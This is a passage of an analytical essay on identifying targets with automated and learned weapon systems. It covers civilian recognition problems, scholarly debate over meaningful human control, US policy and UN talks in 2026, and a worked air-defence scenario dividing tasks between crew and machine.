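Better human approval is not always the best response. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a system sometimes works worse with a person in the loop, such as when ships defend themselves against very fast attacks. In one of the drone experiments, participants also apparently made the more accurate AI slightly less accurate overall. The record shows that approval by an uninformed person is a weak check. A force could respond by informing the person, limiting where it uses the system, or leaving the person out. The best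 choice depends on the target and on what happens if the attack is a mistake.

### Most civilians cannot announce themselves

Engineers designed IFF for forces that could put matching equipment on their own aircraft. Airliners carry civilian transponders, but people on foot, farmers' trucks and fishing boats usually carry nothing that a weapon could query. Combatants and civilians may also use the same kinds of vehicles.

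Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are military. A recogniser flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 civilian ones. It flags 95 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so a flagged vehicle has only a 49% chance of being military.

If 98% of the civilian vehicles could prove what they were, only about two of them would remain on the list, and the chance would rise to 98%. This shows how much identification in air defence depends on transponders. A recogniser for ground targets has to work without them, usually among far more harmless objects.

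Fitting civilians with transponders would create new dangers. An army could track everyone who carried one, and fighters would try to obtain them. Soldiers might also start treating people without one as enemies, including anyone who was too poor to buy one or whose battery had run out.

A crew under "weapons free" may fire at any aircraft that has not been identified as friendly. An attacker who applied that rule in a town would violate Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States has signed the 1977 treaty but not ratified it.

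Recognising an object may still not establish that it is a lawful target, and a recogniser trained to find armed men has not been trained to make that distinction. A soldier who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target, although his uniform and rifle look the same as before. A civilian can lose protection while taking a direct part in the fighting.

Protective emblems are the closest thing civilians have to a transponder. Medical staff and vehicles may display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and developers could train networks to look for these emblems. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions also lets medical aircraft identify themselves with a flashing blue light or through the civilian transponder system. But an emblem protects only certain people and objects, mud or darkness can hide it, and an enemy can paint one on a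 truck.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem to mark the computer systems of hospitals and relief organisations. One proposed design uses cryptographic certificates, so an attacker could check that an emblem was genuine without revealing that it was planning an attack. Wartime transponders could neither prove that a signal was genuine nor conceal who was checking it. But the digital emblem identifies a server or a network, so it would not identify a nurse crossing a road, and an ordinary household would not qualify for one.

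### More evidence, and more ways to combine it badly

Learned systems have one advantage over Patriot's rules, because they can use evidence that is hard to reduce to measurements. Software could monitor several radio channels and compare the messages with a map. In Zabul, a system that matched the radio message about the ridge to the ridge's location might have warned the controller before he requested the strike.

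Software could also point out contradictions. For Iran Air 655, a useful alert would have shown that the aircraft labeled an F-14 had been climbing for five minutes and was currently replying with a civilian code. Even a fixed rule could produce that alert. A learned system is more useful when the contradiction is in a spoken report, a photograph or an unusual flight plan.

If the software combines all the evidence into one percentage, the operator may never see that some of it conflicts. The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. A language model might conclude that three reports confirm the target, even though two of them copied the first. AI also cannot use evidence that never reaches it, such as a friendly reply stuck in another computer, as may have happened on the *Gettysburg*.

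### Scharre, Bode and Watts, and Arkin

Scharre wants to use automation for what it does well while keeping people able to stop it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on the damage it could do before a person regained control. A fault shared by many identical weapons could produce many mistakes in a short time, whereas a tired soldier may shoot the wrong target once. He discusses the Patriot shootdowns at length in *Army of None* (2018) and contrasts the Army's approach with that of the Navy's Aegis crews.

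His reasoning applies well to learned recognition, because copies of a network share its blind spots. It is less clear that a person can be the fail-safe, because someone has to notice the fault first, and a wrong identification may look just like a successful attack until a team reaches the wreckage. Limits on a weapon's operating area, number of shots and running time would contain some of the damage even if nobody noticed the fault.

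Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, are more pessimistic. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four systems involved in shootdowns, including those of Iran Air 655, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and aircraft hit by Patriot missiles. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision and were left with "minimal but impossibly complex" tasks.

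Bode and Watts call human control of automated air-defence systems "meaningless" in two senses. The systems are too fast and complicated for operators to deliberate properly, and each new automated function has reduced what people expect an operator to do. At least 89 armed forces use such systems, and Bode and Watts argue that this practice has quietly set a low standard for human control while diplomats debate future weapons. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament, Watts urged the government to learn from automated systems already in use.

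One proposal for meaningful control sets three conditions besides the ability to abort an attack. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation, and must be able to question the machine's decision. The false belief about the bomber's camera over Zabul and the missing air picture at the battery that shot down the Tornado were real failures to meet these conditions.

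The case for a general erosion of control is weaker. Bode and Watts studied failures, and nobody keeps a comparable record of times when a supervisor stopped a bad launch. Automation also played very different roles in their cases. Aegis measured the airliner's climb correctly in 1988, and Iran blamed the 2020 shootdown on a crew that had misaligned its radar. Patriot is the clearest example of a machine's classification misleading people.

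Bode and Watts's first condition is also hard to apply to a neural network. If an operator must know exactly how the network reached its answer, few networks would qualify. If the operator only has to know when it tends to fail, thorough testing might be enough, at least for the situations the testers thought of. Bode and Watts want their conditions included in international law, so the reading that states adopted would matter a great deal.

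The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot need not fire first to protect itself, feels no fear or anger, and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person. He also thought machines could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit new information to what they already expect, and cited the *Vincennes* as an example. He wants machines to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, even if imperfectly, and has supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they can meet that standard.

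Much of the history of friendly fire supports him. The gunners at Sicily fired because they were frightened and others were firing. A machine that could wait for better evidence at the risk of its own destruction might have spared many of the transports. But a missile battery protecting thousands of soldiers cannot take that risk as freely.

The *Vincennes* is a weaker example for Arkin than it appears. An automatic system using the ship's data would not have misread the aircraft as descending, but it would still have needed a rule for an unidentified aircraft that approached without answering warnings. If that rule followed Admiral Crowe's reasoning and treated such an aircraft as hostile, the system might have fired too, perhaps sooner. A learned system can also acquire something like an expectation that pickup trucks are armed, if most of those in its training pictures carried machine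 guns.

Arkin's claim is at least testable. Researchers could give trained crews and machines the same realistic encounters, including rare and deceptive ones, and compare how often each attacked the wrong target. They would also have to count the attackers that each failed to engage, since a machine that never fired would make no mistaken attacks. No public test has done this convincingly for a weapon in real war conditions.

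Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) offer a way to reconcile some of these views by rejecting a single rule of human control for every weapon. They argue that milder control may be enough for some defensive systems and for weapons in very restricted surroundings. A system that intercepts rockets over open water would face different requirements from one that searches for vehicles in a town. The argument for milder control is weaker if the sky around the defensive system also contains airliners and returning friendly jets.

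### What US policy and the UN require

The main US policy, the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), what counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. When the Pentagon issued the current version, an official told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

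The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of them before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption makes sense for incoming missiles, where delay is dangerous, but the exempted systems are similar to Patriot and Aegis, which have the best-documented record of misidentification.

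The directive also aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force harms people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. It is unclear how this applies to mistaken identity. Rogers intended to destroy the track he fired at, but not an airliner. If testers count only cases where a weapon hits something other than the selected track, they will miss errors like his, which killed 290 people.

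In 2026, publications disagreed about whether the human-judgement rule still applied. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo in January had apparently removed it. Later publications, including an article in The Cove, an Australian Army journal, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), treat the directive as still in force. The memo may have changed priorities without formally cancelling the directive.

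On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person who watches afterwards and switches off a faulty system could satisfy that definition, but the correction would come too late to stop a first missile aimed at an airliner.

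The order also defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. This is the right property to test in a learned recogniser, provided testers use conditions its developers did not prepare for.

Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with more specific requirements. It would require that people be able to supervise and stop the systems, and that the systems record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft largely follows a bill by senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The version published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would also require personnel to monitor deployed AI-enabled weapons consistently.

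The most useful proposal may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A shared record could have connected the false missile tracks that Patriot crews saw in Jordan and Kuwait in 2003. It would also help correct the bias in studies that look only at fatal accidents. The Arms Control Association says the draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose funding the Pentagon's own budget request would cut by two-thirds. The committee approved the draft, but that did not make it law.

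Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The decision does not set a standard for how a weapon must identify a target or what a person must check.

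### One unknown track

Suppose an air-defence crew is protecting a port. Its radar detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying towards the port at 130 metres per second. The aircraft does not answer a Mode 5 query. The crew must launch an interceptor before the aircraft is 15 kilometres away, which leaves:

(60,000 m − 15,000 m) ÷ 130 m/s ≈ 346 seconds

That is almost six minutes, long enough for people to do more than approve a label. One reasonable division of the work would be:

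| Step | Who does it | What happens with this track | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Machine | The radar picks up repeated echoes | A computer can search the whole sky for hours without losing concentration |
| Correlation | Machine; a person settles conflicts | The computer joins data from two radars and a camera, and marks a third report as a copy | Reports arrive too fast to match by hand, but copies must not look like confirmation |
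| Type | Machine suggests; a person can reject | The network suggests a large propeller-driven drone, with "none of these" as another option | It can compare many shapes quickly, but its training may not have included this one |
| Allegiance | Person, using evidence the machine collects | The computer finds that an ally's surveillance drone is overdue | Several forces fly similar drones, and a damaged friend may be silent |
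| Hostile declaration | A named officer | The officer asks the ally before deciding | Silence and type do not prove hostility, and someone must answer for the decision |
| Firing | The officer with authority to fire | The interceptor is ready, but a separate lock prevents launch | There is time to check, and preparing to fire must not release the missile |
| Abort | Any crew member, or the machine | A valid friendly reply after launch would stop the interceptor | A mistaken abort may leave time for another shot, but nobody can undo a hit |

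The officer should look at the flight path and the camera picture before seeing the network's label, because in this case the officer has real evidence to judge.

The ally replies that it lost contact with its drone 20 minutes ago. This explains the silence and makes it more likely that the aircraft is friendly, but it does not prove that this is the missing drone. The crew can turn a better camera towards it or send a fighter to look. If they still have not identified it at 15 kilometres, the officer has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Shooting down a friendly drone would cost money but kill nobody on board, so the officer can accept a higher risk of error than with a possible airliner. The system should therefore display the estimated probability that nobody is aboard as a separate figure.

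A ballistic missile would require a different division of work between people and the machine, because at 1.5 kilometres per second it would cover the whole 60 kilometres in 40 seconds. People could decide in advance to let the machine fire, but only for a limited time and only at objects much faster than any aircraft in the area. Two radars should each have to measure that speed independently, so that a mismatch between them cannot cause a jet to be classified as a missile. The crew should still be able to abort, though they might catch few mistakes in the time available.

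There is usually no such deadline for a silent truck on a road. Software could find the truck and suggest its type, but a person would need separate evidence that it was a military target and would have to leave it alone if doubt remained.
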